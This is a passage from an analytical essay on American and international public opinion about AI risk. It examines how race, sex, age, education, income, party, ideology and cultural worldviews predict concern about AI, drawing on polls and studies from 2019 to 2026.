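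Other surveys also found that white people were no calmer about AI than others. Identifying as white predicted nothing in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*. Imagining the Digital Future, a research center at Elon University, found that white Americans were generally more likely than Black Americans to expect AI to have a negative impact on matters from privacy to elections. *From tools to thieves* (2025), which collected the metaphors people use for AI, found that nonwhite participants, and Black participants in particular, trusted it more.

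None of these results isolates white men, because each treats race and sex as separate traits. A regression would need a term for the combination, and white men may be unusual in a way that separate averages by race and by sex conceal. But a race effect like the one in the 1994 result would be strong enough to show up in those averages, and the race difference there runs in the opposite direction, so the pattern for AI is better described as a male effect.

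White people's privileged place in the AI industry hasn't made them view AI more favorably, which counts somewhat against the idea that power explains these differences. The gender gap fits that idea better. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that Americans see the views of both men and white adults as relatively well represented in the design of AI, and that 31% of men and 18% of women thought AI more likely to benefit than harm them personally. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gender gap, because 81% of male AI experts and 64% of female ones expected to benefit.

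### Age

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by age up to June 2026, when 3,488 adults took part.

| More concerned than excited | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Gap, oldest minus youngest |
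|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 12 |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 16 |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 19 |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 20 |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 9 |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 4 |

In 2023 and 2024, concern about AI was about 20 points higher among older adults than younger ones. Two years later the gap was 4 points, and adults under 30 were more concerned than those aged 50 to 64.

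Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, concern rose by similar amounts in all four age groups (13, 14, 16 and 16 points, from youngest to oldest), as one would expect if everyone was responding to the same news. From 2024 to 2026 the changes differed by age. Concern rose by 16 points among the youngest and 4 among people aged 30 to 49, fell by 9 among those aged 50 to 64, and did not change among the oldest.

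Concern about jobs is a likely reason for the second stage. The share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. An Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026 found young adults more likely than older ones to worry that AI will replace jobs they depend on, but also more likely to think its economic gains will benefit everyone (YouGov, 2026). Some of the change may also come from turnover in the age group, since roughly four in ten of the under-30s of 2026 were under 18 in 2021.

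Early on, younger people were more worried than older people about extinction from AI. In spring 2023, when Pew's older respondents were much warier of AI in general, YouGov found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and older to be at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities also found that April that older respondents considered extinction from AI less likely. Older people were far more skeptical that AI would surpass human intelligence, which would explain much of the difference. They were still the strongest supporters of a pause, so age, like gender, predicts belief in the risk differently from support for caution.

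In a June 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, a majority of every age group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree. A Quinnipiac poll that spring found that 54% of Americans thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reports that the pollster's analyst described the pessimism as general "with the exception of the youngest Americans."

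A young person could consistently hold all these views, thinking extinction quite possible, expecting AI to help on balance, and doubting that it belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war. Young people may also simply have been more likely to take any lurid possibility seriously, since YouGov's first poll that month found them more concerned about human extinction in general. Either way, which age group seemed most worried in 2023 depended on which of the three views a poll measured.

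With other traits held fixed, age predicts even general concern only weakly. It predicted nothing in the Clearer Thinking study. In the August 2024 Pew data that Rafe and colleagues used, compared with people aged 30 to 49, adults aged 65 and over had about half the odds of being unworried. They also had 30% lower odds of being extremely alarmed, so they were more likely to fall between those extremes.

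### Education and income

In 2019, education and income were among the best predictors of support for AI. GovAI reports that 57% of people with a four-year degree supported its development, compared with 29% of those with a high-school education or less. Support was 59% in households with incomes above $100,000 and 33% in those below $30,000. Education and income both remained predictors in the regression. One possible reason GovAI gives is that people with little education or low incomes tend to hold the jobs most threatened by automation.

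In a Fox News poll, 54% of voters in households with incomes of $100,000 or more viewed AI favorably, compared with 43% of voters overall. Among women without a college degree, 60% viewed it unfavorably. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, more educated respondents also had a more positive view of AI.

Newer studies that control for other traits find much weaker effects of education and income, or effects in the opposite direction. Rafe and colleagues detected no effect of education and a small effect of income in the unexpected direction. Each step up a nine-step scale of family income lowered the odds of being unworried by 5%, so the odds were about a third lower at the top of the scale than at the bottom. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* also found that higher income went with greater general concern. In the Clearer Thinking study, neither education nor income predicted anything.

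Some of the decline may be real, because the people who liked AI best had the most room to become less favorable. Stevens Institute of Technology (2023), a university in New Jersey, found that 38% of adults thought AI's positives in everyday life outweighed its negatives in 2023, down from 48% in 2021, and that the drop was concentrated among the better educated and better paid. Some of the decline probably comes from differences between the polls' questions. Fox asked whether people like AI, and Pew asked how much specific harms concern them. A well-paid lawyer who uses AI daily could answer "favorable" to Fox and "very concerned" to Pew about privacy.

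There is little evidence on how education and income relate to concern about extinction specifically. In Clearer Thinking's data, neither education nor income had a correlation above 0.15 with concern about superintelligence or ceding control to AI. Rethink Priorities found in April 2023 that daily worry about AI varied little between groups. People with at most a high-school education were slightly more likely not to worry at all, and richer people were slightly more likely to worry a little. These differences are in the direction that Andreessen or Crawford might expect, but they are small and are about worry over AI's negative effects in general.

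Experience in the technology industry doesn't predict concern either. When YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, 43% of those who had ever worked in the industry said they were, compared with 41% of all adults.

### Rich, educated men

Crawford's remark about affluent white men concerned only the loudest voices, but people often take it to mean that nobody else worries about AI catastrophe. In surveys of general AI attitude, the group that fits her description is the least worried. Stevens identified AI's biggest supporters in 2023 as Millennial men with higher education and incomes above $100,000.

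Millions of people other than rich, educated men also worry about extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, and 38% were very concerned. Men with a degree and a household income above $100,000 can't be far off one in ten American adults. If they are one in ten and all of them were very concerned, 63 of the other 90 adults in every 100 (70%) would still be concerned, and 28 (31%) would be very concerned. Rich, educated men might still be somewhat more worried than other people.

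The same arithmetic can't rule out that rich, educated men are overrepresented among people who dismiss the risk, because only 25% of Quinnipiac's respondents were not concerned. If all the rich, educated men were in that group, they would make up 40% of it, which would give some support to the idea that people who do well out of the present order tend to be dismissive. The totals can't settle this, but correlations with concern can help, since each is the same size as the correlation with dismissal, with the sign reversed. For superintelligence, Clearer Thinking found none above 0.15 with sex, education or income. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure for any one of them could be as high as about 0.24, which would explain 6% of the variance. That leaves room for a modest tilt towards men or the wealthy among the dismissive, and equally for one among the concerned.

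## Political party and ideology

In 2023, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. By September 2026, Democrats were more worried, by over 20 points on some questions. In between, a Republican president who publicly opposed slowing AI down had replaced a Democrat. People's temperaments presumably changed much less, so the reversal helps distinguish the influence of party politics from that of temperament, which would be hard to do with a single poll.

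### How the gap reversed

Pew has the longest record of opinion by party, from asking whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports the results, counting independents who lean toward a party as members of it. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and the Republican share was higher. By 2023, the shares were 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. In June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults from its probability panel, they were 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans.

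The 13-point gap closed because Republicans' concern fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025 while Democrats' rose by five. Democrats' concern had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president and while concern was rising in every age group. ChatGPT is a more likely cause of that earlier rise than anything a politician did.

Polls from September 2026 found Democrats much more concerned about AI than Republicans. In a survey of 2,140 adults from a probability panel, conducted by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC on September 24–28, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a YouGov poll for The Economist about a week earlier, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans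 expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

Neither poll repeated Pew's question, so they can't simply extend its series. Democrats might already have led on speed or seriousness in 2023 if anyone had asked. A question that YouGov did repeat, about AI causing the end of humanity, is better evidence of a real reversal. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026.

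Of these questions, this one also comes closest to asking about AI catastrophe. Unlike the September polls, it shows that conservatives were about as concerned in 2026 as they had been three years earlier, and that nearly all of the new gap comes from a change among liberals. Part of the gap may reflect views of technology in general, because when YouGov asked about any technology ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

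Clearer Thinking ran a survey after Pew found the parties level and before the 2026 polls. Its October 2025 regression found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. The sample was too small to detect a gap of a few points, but it would probably have detected one as wide as those found in September 2026.

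### Where the parties differ and where they agree

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same panel about many aspects of AI in 2026, which makes it easier to see which views differ by party. The figures below come from its summer survey, except those for the economy and medical research, which it asked about only in the spring.

| Annenberg's question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
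| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI will be bad for the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Opposed to new data centers nearby | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| AI will be bad for the economy | 45% | 30% | 15 |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| AI will be bad for children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
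| AI will be bad for the United States overall | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| AI will be bad for medical research | 17% | 13% | 4 |

The parties differ most on regulation and the environment, which they disagreed about long before ChatGPT. Democrats who expect industry to pollute and Republicans who think regulators usually do harm can apply those views to AI without knowing much about it. The gaps are narrower on privacy and children's safety, which are less clearly one party's issue. The gap on AI's overall effect on the country is small enough that it could be due to chance.

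Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, Labow reports. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten of all adults rated it that highly. The parties also agreed about protecting workers and promoting innovation, but Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm.

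The agreement is relevant because losing control of AI is one of the two outcomes that count as AI catastrophe. But agreeing is fairly easy, since hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that human control is unimportant. A question that includes a tradeoff is more demanding. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 86% of adults said yes while 9% said no. If Republicans are about three in ten adults, at most 30% of them said no, even if every "no" came from a Republican.

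The parties differ over how much to give up for AI safety when China is the rival. Politico's September poll found Americans split over whether to slow AI development and risk falling behind. According to Goddard's summary, Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. People can hold that view and still worry about AI, because they may think falling behind is the worse danger.

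### How much of the difference party explains

Among Democrats, 76% say that AI is developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. Despite this 22-point gap, party accounts for only about 5% of the variance in answers if the two groups are equally numerous (0.11² ÷ (0.65 × 0.35), where 0.65 is the overall share and 0.11 is each party's distance from it).

The same arithmetic works for any pair of percentages. The comparison below includes four results from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16.

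| Answer, September 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's work as president | 4% | 77% | 55% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 19% |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 6% |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 5% |
| Prioritize safety over innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 1% |
| Trump prioritizes safety over innovation in AI | 3% | 28% | 12% |

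Americans' views of AI are far less divided by party than their views of the president, and the parties barely differ on whether safety or innovation matters more. Ideology explains about 3% of the variation in liberals' and conservatives' answers about AI ending humanity (61% against 44%), up from less than 0.1% in 2023.

Party is also a poor predictor of an individual's views. Knowing someone's party doesn't help in guessing whether they think AI is moving too fast, since most people in both parties do. On the question about very serious risks, knowing their party raises the share of correct guesses only from 59% to 62%.

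Careless answers make the effect of party look smaller than it is. If the 64% ceiling from Annenberg's repeated interviews also applies to answers about speed, party would explain about 8% of the differences in settled views. That is more than most traits explain, but over nine-tenths of the disagreement would still be within the parties.

### Why the parties traded places

The change of president is the simplest explanation. People tend to view events more negatively when the party they oppose is in power, which can affect their answers about AI even if neither party has talked about it. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats while Joe Biden was president, the parties were equally concerned five months into Donald Trump's second term, and Democrats were much more concerned by the end of its second year. This also explains why the gap is so wide on the question about government regulation,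 since in 2026 it was partly a question about Trump's government.

However, the presidency has changed parties only once since Pew began its series, and AI improved greatly in that time. If the theory is right, the gap should reverse again when a Democrat next becomes president.

A more specific explanation is that people take cues from party leaders. Most people have little time to study AI, so they adopt the position of a leader they trust on other subjects, and they may adopt the opposite of the position held by a leader they distrust. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) summarizes research suggesting that on polarized issues people tend to side with their own party's politicians and rely less on substantive arguments.

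Party leaders can create a partisan gap in views on AI risk only if they take positions, the two sides' positions differ, and voters find out about them. There should therefore be no gap while leaders are silent or divided, and one should open once they take sides. Experiments that show some respondents a leader's statement can test this more directly than polls.

The timing roughly fits the idea that Republican voters follow their party's signals. Republican leaders were divided in 2025, when Tech Brew (2025) describes a populist wing at odds with the party's Silicon Valley allies. That summer, 99 senators voted down a moratorium on state AI laws. Pew found Republicans and Democrats about equally concerned in June of that year. By the autumn of 2026, Trump had called fears of extinction a hoax, and Fortune reports that he opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. The September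 polls show wide gaps between the parties. But Republicans' concern had already fallen nine points by June 2025, when the party's signals were still mixed.

Many Republicans also don't know Trump's position on AI or don't share it. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans thought he put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first and the rest weren't sure. A Republican who wants safety and believes Trump does too has no reason to feel at odds with him. More than half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, a view Trump was arguing against.

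Republicans have moved in the opposite direction from the president. Between Annenberg's spring and summer 2026 surveys, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. The share of Republicans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% to 58%, a change that could be due to chance. Something other than the president was moving opinion on data centers in both parties.

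Voters don't seem to see AI as either party's issue. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, and 39% told AP-NORC that neither could be trusted to handle it well. When Fox News asked voters in April which party would do better, 51% named the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. If a party's own supporters doubt its competence on AI, it probably doesn't strongly influence their views on the subject.

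### Which party moved?

Party cues could explain either concern or dismissiveness about AI risk, so the symmetry rule requires checking both. Liberals' concern about extinction rose by 19 points while conservatives' hardly changed, and these figures fit two explanations. Liberals may have become worried because Trump was dismissive, in which case the concerned were following party cues. Or perhaps concern would have risen in both groups as AI improved, but Trump's signals held conservatives back, in which case the dismissive were following party cues.

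Choosing between them would require knowing what people would have thought without any cue. Independents are the closest to such a baseline. Among them, 45% considered AI's risks very serious, 8 points below Democrats and 16 above Republicans. In Annenberg's summer survey, 46% of independents expected AI to be bad for the country, more than in either party. In Fox's poll, 64% of independents viewed AI unfavorably, compared with 61% of Democrats.

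On each of those measures, independents are closer to Democrats than to Republicans. This suggests that it is Republicans who have departed from the baseline, but I wouldn't put much weight on it.

Annenberg interviewed 157 independents, so the margin of error for that group is about ten points. Independents may also be reacting to the president, since 63% of the independents in *Trump and AI* disapproved of his performance.

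### AI companies and jobs

Opinions of the companies that build AI have also split along party lines. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of America's most visible companies, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Over the past year, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had come to see AI more positively.

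Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of 1 point. It had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Democrats had turned against AI in general, Anthropic should have lost support along with its competitors. The gaps seem to depend on a company's relationship with the administration, which fits a partisan explanation. But people's opinions of a company are very different from their estimates of extinction risk, and dislike of the companies could as easily result from worry about AI as cause it.

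Occupation is another possible explanation, because Democrats and Republicans tend to do different work. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) analyzed 34,749 responses that Gallup collected from 17,369 American workers in 2024 and 2025. Democrats were 4.8 points more likely than Republicans to use AI at work at least a few times a week. Controlling for education shrank the gap to 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. After further controls for demographics, occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to use AI that often.

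By the paper's figures, differences in education account for 4.0 points of the 4.8-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in frequent AI use. College graduates were 16.2 points more likely to use AI frequently than workers with no college education, and those with some college were 5.3 points more likely. Among Democrats, 57% had a degree and 23% had some college, compared with 30% for each among Republicans. The difference in degrees adds 0.27 × 16.2 = 4.4 points to the party gap, and the difference in partial college subtracts 0.07 × 5.3 = 0.4 points.

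This convincingly explains who uses AI at work, but not who worries about it. Frequent users generally view AI more favorably, so Democrats' greater use should make them less worried. The difference in jobs has also been steady, so it can't by itself have reversed the gap in opinion. On an index of how much language models could speed up a job's tasks, Democrats averaged 0.465 and Republicans 0.443 in the spring of 2024, and 0.459 and 0.433 at the end of 2025.

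It could do so if office work came to look more threatened as AI improved. More Democrats than Republicans would then expect to lose their jobs, but in Gallup's data 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it likely that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Yet when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed employed people in the spring of 2026, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans said they worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Some of the contrast may come from the later date or from the mention of hours. This may also be another case where members of the two parties give similar odds but report different amounts of worry. If so, some of the party gap on AI's risks could be a gap in how alarmed people say they are.

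Republican concern about AI fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025 in Pew's surveys, and many Republicans must have changed their answers, because party switching alone is an implausible explanation. Pew compares whoever counts as a Republican each year, so an influx of technology enthusiasts would lower Republican concern even if nobody changed their mind. But if the Republicans of 2023 had stayed at 59% and only 30% of newcomers were concerned, newcomers would need to make up 31% of the party by 2025 to produce the fall.

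### Elected officials

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans had similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits. Most officials expected AI to lead to more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%). The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023.

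The officials differed by party mainly on what to do about AI. In 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans thought the government should regulate it. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, the shares were 84% and 68%. Support rose much more among Republicans, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16.

Local officials follow politics closely and hear national leaders' signals sooner than most voters do, so if their party had given them a view of AI's dangers, their answers should have reflected it. In 2023 they mostly didn't. In the same survey, taken under Biden and before the public gap in concern reversed, Democrats were more in favor of regulating AI than Republicans were, so Annenberg's 22-point gap on regulation can't be entirely a reaction to Trump.

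### What the reversal means for theories of temperament

Pew's data up to 2023 fit the familiar theory that conservatives fear AI more because they dislike disruption. The polls of 2026 instead fit the theory that liberals fear it more because they are more sensitive to harm and more suspicious of corporations. Someone who looked at only one of these periods could have found a persuasive psychological explanation for its results.

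A fixed trait can't explain a gap between conservatives and liberals that changes direction unless the trait's connection to AI changes too. Suppose conservatives have always scored one point higher than liberals on some scale of temperament. To match YouGov's figures on AI ending humanity, that point would have to add 3 percentage points of concern in 2023 and subtract 17 in 2026. The change would have to come from whatever altered the meaning of AI for people with that temperament, and the most likely causes are the president, the companies around him and the state of the technology.

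Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI catastrophe in 2023, and 44% of conservatives were still worried in 2026. It is therefore wrong to treat worry as a liberal anxiety or dismissal as a symptom of conservatism.

Stable ideology better explains views on regulation. Democrats favored it more than Republicans did among officials in 2022 and 2023 and among the public in 2026, under presidents of both parties, as would be expected if people applied long-standing views about how much government should do to AI. The concerned and the dismissive disagree about how likely the danger is, which is a separate question from how strictly to regulate it.

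### Left and right outside the United States

Other countries can help show whether being on the left or right is generally connected with views on AI, because in most of them AI hasn't been a contest between one president and his opponents. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation on a seven-point scale. Older, richer and better-educated people agreed more, as did those who saw AI as a high risk, but political ideology made no significant difference.

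The researchers also showed people pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and operated either nationally or internationally. People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, and this preference was stronger among those who perceived more risk from AI. Left-right ideology didn't affect these preferences.

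The result doesn't rule out a divide within individual countries, because the analysis of support for regulation pools all seven. Opposite patterns in two of them could cancel out, and "left" doesn't mean the same thing in China as in Germany. The question is also easier to agree with than Annenberg's. A Republican can think that AI requires regulation and that Trump's government has regulated it enough, which may be why the American parties differ so much on Annenberg's question while ideology hardly matters on this one.

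Respondents in this study were not asked to estimate the chance of extinction. In Britain, Reform UK supporters tended to name AI as a possible cause of extinction, though this may be a side effect of their leaving out climate change. If it isn't, it suggests that the British right was more likely than the left to see AI as an extinction risk in 2024, whereas American conservatives were less worried than liberals in 2026.

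## Cultural worldviews

Republicans and Democrats swapped positions on AI within three years, so partisan positions may be too changeable to reveal much about why a person fears or dismisses it. Some researchers who study attitudes to risk look instead at a more lasting trait they call a cultural worldview, which is a person's preference about how to order society. They have used it to explain disputes over nuclear power, gun control and climate change. If it also explains the dispute over AI catastrophe, that dispute may partly be about what a good society looks like.

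### Grid and group

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the cultural theory of risk in *Risk and Culture* (1982). Douglas had noticed that a society's beliefs about danger tend to protect its rules. *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions* (Lord, 2018) retells her example of the Hima of Uganda, who reserved the care of cattle for men. The Hima believed that contact with women would make cattle sick, and that a man whose wife committed adultery would suffer a fatal arrow wound. Both beliefs gave people a reason to keep to their roles. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people in industrial societies choose which dangers to fear in much the same way.

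They classified ways of life on two dimensions, group and grid. Group is how closely people's lives are tied to a collective, from fending for themselves to depending on one another. Grid is how much rank, sex, age or family background decides what a person may do, from anyone being able to take any role to everyone having a set place. Combining the two gives four worldviews, each with its own typical fears.

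| Worldview | Group | Grid | Preferred or expected order | Typical fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | Strong | High | Clear ranks and respect for authority | Crime, unrest, social deviance |
| Egalitarian | Strong | Low | A community of equals | Industry, new technology, inequality |
| Individualist | Weak | Low | Free people making their own bargains | Overregulation, war, disrupted markets |
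| Fatalist | Weak | High | Other people make the rules | No consistent set |

Environmental danger is the standard example. According to the theory, individualists tend to dismiss it because taking it seriously would lead to limits on commerce, which they value. Hierarchists dismiss it because a warning about industry implies that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians already blame commerce for injustice, so they readily believe that it also harms the environment. The theory meets the symmetry rule because it explains alarm and calm by the same kind of cause.

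Its prediction for AI is less clear. If people see AI as one more product of big business, egalitarians should be alarmed and individualists calm. But an AI that escaped human control would overturn every rank in society, which should alarm hierarchists, and individualists might fear a power that nobody can bargain with. The anthropologist Åsa Boholm, whose criticism Lord summarizes, calls this kind of explanation circular. According to the theory, people fear whatever threatens their way of life, but it doesn't explain how they recognize the threat. Researchers can test the theory on AI only if they commit to a prediction before seeing the answers.

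### Rival ways to measure a worldview

Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, produced the first survey measures of cultural worldviews around 1990. He built separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism from a survey of San Francisco and Oakland, and later added fatalism. For example, agreeing that "in this country, the most able rise to the top" raised a person's individualism score.

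In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan criticizes these scales because answers to items within a scale often correlated poorly, and because the same person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. The theory makes no definite prediction for such a person.

Kahan and his collaborators replaced the four scales with two. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and includes items on whether the push for equal rights has gone too far. The other runs from individualism to communitarianism and includes items on whether government interferes too much in daily life or should guarantee everyone's basic needs. Each person gets one position on each scale, so nobody can count as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. The scales are consistent in American samples, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 for a six-item version of the hierarchy scale and 0.76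 for the six individualism items. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of related items and is at most 1.

Critics object that two scales leave out fatalism and merge hierarchy with the absence of egalitarianism. The psychologist Sander van der Linden also argues that the approach defines culture, values and political ideology in terms of one another, which makes it hard to tell what the scales measure. This matters for questions about regulating AI, because the individualism scale includes dislike of government interference.

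### How identity-protective cognition works

Douglas and Wildavsky said little about how people come to hold beliefs that suit their group. Kahan explains this as identity-protective cognition. People rely on their group for friendship, work and self-respect, so they have a stake in sharing its beliefs. They tend to trust experts who seem to share their values, to remember evidence that supports their side, and to look harder for flaws in evidence that doesn't. They can do this while sincerely believing they are following the evidence.

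People have an incentive to agree with their social group about climate change, because one person's opinion has no measurable effect on the climate but can have a large effect on that person's social life. *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives the hypothetical examples of an Oklahoma City oil-refinery worker who expresses anxiety about climate change and a Boston English professor who calls the scientific consensus a hoax, both of whom might lose friends. The same reasoning applies to most people's views on AI catastrophe. It applies less well to the few hundred people who run AI companies or write the rules for them, because their mistakes could harm everyone, including themselves.

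People divide by worldview over a danger only after it has become a sign of group membership. Lord describes two experiments by Kahan and his colleagues on how that can happen. In the first, people who read only a definition of nanotechnology did not divide by worldview over its risks. Those who read balanced information about its possible harms and benefits did, with egalitarian communitarians the most worried and hierarchical individualists the least. In the second, hierarchical individualists saw more risk in the Zika virus when the text linked it to immigration, and egalitarian communitarians saw more when the text linked it to climate change.

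The Zika result shows how the theory could explain a reversal like the one between the parties. People's worldviews could have stayed the same while the stories they associate with AI changed. This possibility makes the theory more plausible but also harder to refute, because some story could explain almost any pattern.

### The signature prediction

Identity-protective cognition predicts, as few other theories do, that people with different worldviews will disagree more about a danger the more they know. If people use their reasoning to defend their group's position, those who know more should be better at it. More knowledgeable people should instead agree more if the disagreement comes from a lack of information or careless reasoning.

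Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. The researchers also combined participants' answers to basic science questions and mathematical word problems into a single score. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change 3.15 on average, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 7.4. That gap is about 1.25 times the standard deviation of the whole sample's ratings, and it is larger than the gap that political measures alone would predict between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

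Egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists were further apart at higher scores. The score's correlation with concern was 0.08 in the first group and −0.12 in the second. The gap on nuclear power was also wider at higher scores. These correlations are small. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of about three points, moving from one standard deviation below the average score to one above would widen the gap by roughly 2 × 3 × (0.08 + 0.12) = 1.2 points. Most of the four-point gap was there regardless of knowledge. Still, according to the information account, the gap should shrink as knowledge increases, and it widened instead.

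### Worldviews and AI in 2021

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) conducted the most thorough study of worldviews and AI, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* In April and May 2021 they surveyed 425 computing students and 3,524 American adults from an online panel with quotas for age, gender, race and region.

Participants answered four questions on each of four values: individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion (caution in everyday life) and techno-skepticism (distrust of new technology and the people who develop it). The questions on the first two came from Kahan's scales. Participants then read a short definition of AI. They said whether AI would benefit them personally and society as a whole, and how much they supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it.

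The researchers analyzed the public's answers with a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together. The model estimates a value such as individualism from what a person's four answers about it have in common, which removes some of the noise in each answer. It also estimates how strongly these values, along with traits such as age, income and political orientation, predict the benefits people expect from AI, and how strongly the values, traits and expected benefits predict support for AI. The software searches for the estimates that best reproduce the correlations in the data.

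To find out how much the values matter, the researchers refitted the model with all 20 paths from the four values to the five AI answers set to zero. The variance explained (R²) in each version was as follows.

| Answer about AI | Without value paths | With value paths |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 0.134 | 0.274 |
| It will benefit society | 0.110 | 0.262 |
| Support for using it | 0.461 | 0.470 |
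| Support for careful management | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| Support for government regulation | 0.084 | 0.201 |

Adding the values to the model more than doubled the variance explained for every answer except support for use. They barely improved that one because both versions of the model predict it from the benefits people expect. Someone who thinks AI will do good generally wants people to use it, so the high R² does little to explain where either opinion comes from.

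The figures are also less reliable than they look. When the researchers fitted a third version of the model without the paths from expected benefits to support, the R² for support for use rose from 0.470 to 0.774. Removing predictors from an ordinary regression can't increase the variance explained, but it can in this kind of model, because the estimates for the remaining paths adjust to fit correlations that the removed paths had accounted for. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues advise caution about the R² for support for use.

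### Why egalitarians liked AI

Individualists were more supportive of AI, as they are of most technologies. Egalitarians were also more supportive, contrary to what researchers usually find. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated decisions would weaken unfair hierarchies, perhaps because a machine seems less likely to be biased than a boss or an official. They also note that AI developers were becoming more aware at the time that their systems can be biased.

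A more mundane explanation is agreement bias, the habit of saying yes to survey statements. The researchers first tried a version of Kahan's scales that mixes statements for and against each value, but the answers had poor internal consistency in two small pilot surveys, so they kept only statements in favor. A person who agrees with everything would then score as both an individualist and an egalitarian, and would probably express support for AI too. That would make both values predict support, as they did. Agreement bias would also explain why risk aversion predicted support for AI, when cautious people might be expected to support it less.

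The study contains some evidence against this, since the main results hardly changed when the researchers excluded the least attentive quarter of participants. But attentive participants can still lean toward agreeing.

Livingston's *Artificial Intelligence Aversion in Public Policy* (2024) provides a better check because its method is much less sensitive to agreement bias. He showed 834 American adults four paragraphs, each describing one of the four worldviews, and asked how well each fitted them. He assigned people to the worldview they rated highest and left out those with a tie, so a habit of giving high ratings would not push anyone toward a particular worldview. He predicted that hierarchists and individualists would be less averse to AI in public policy than egalitarians and fatalists.

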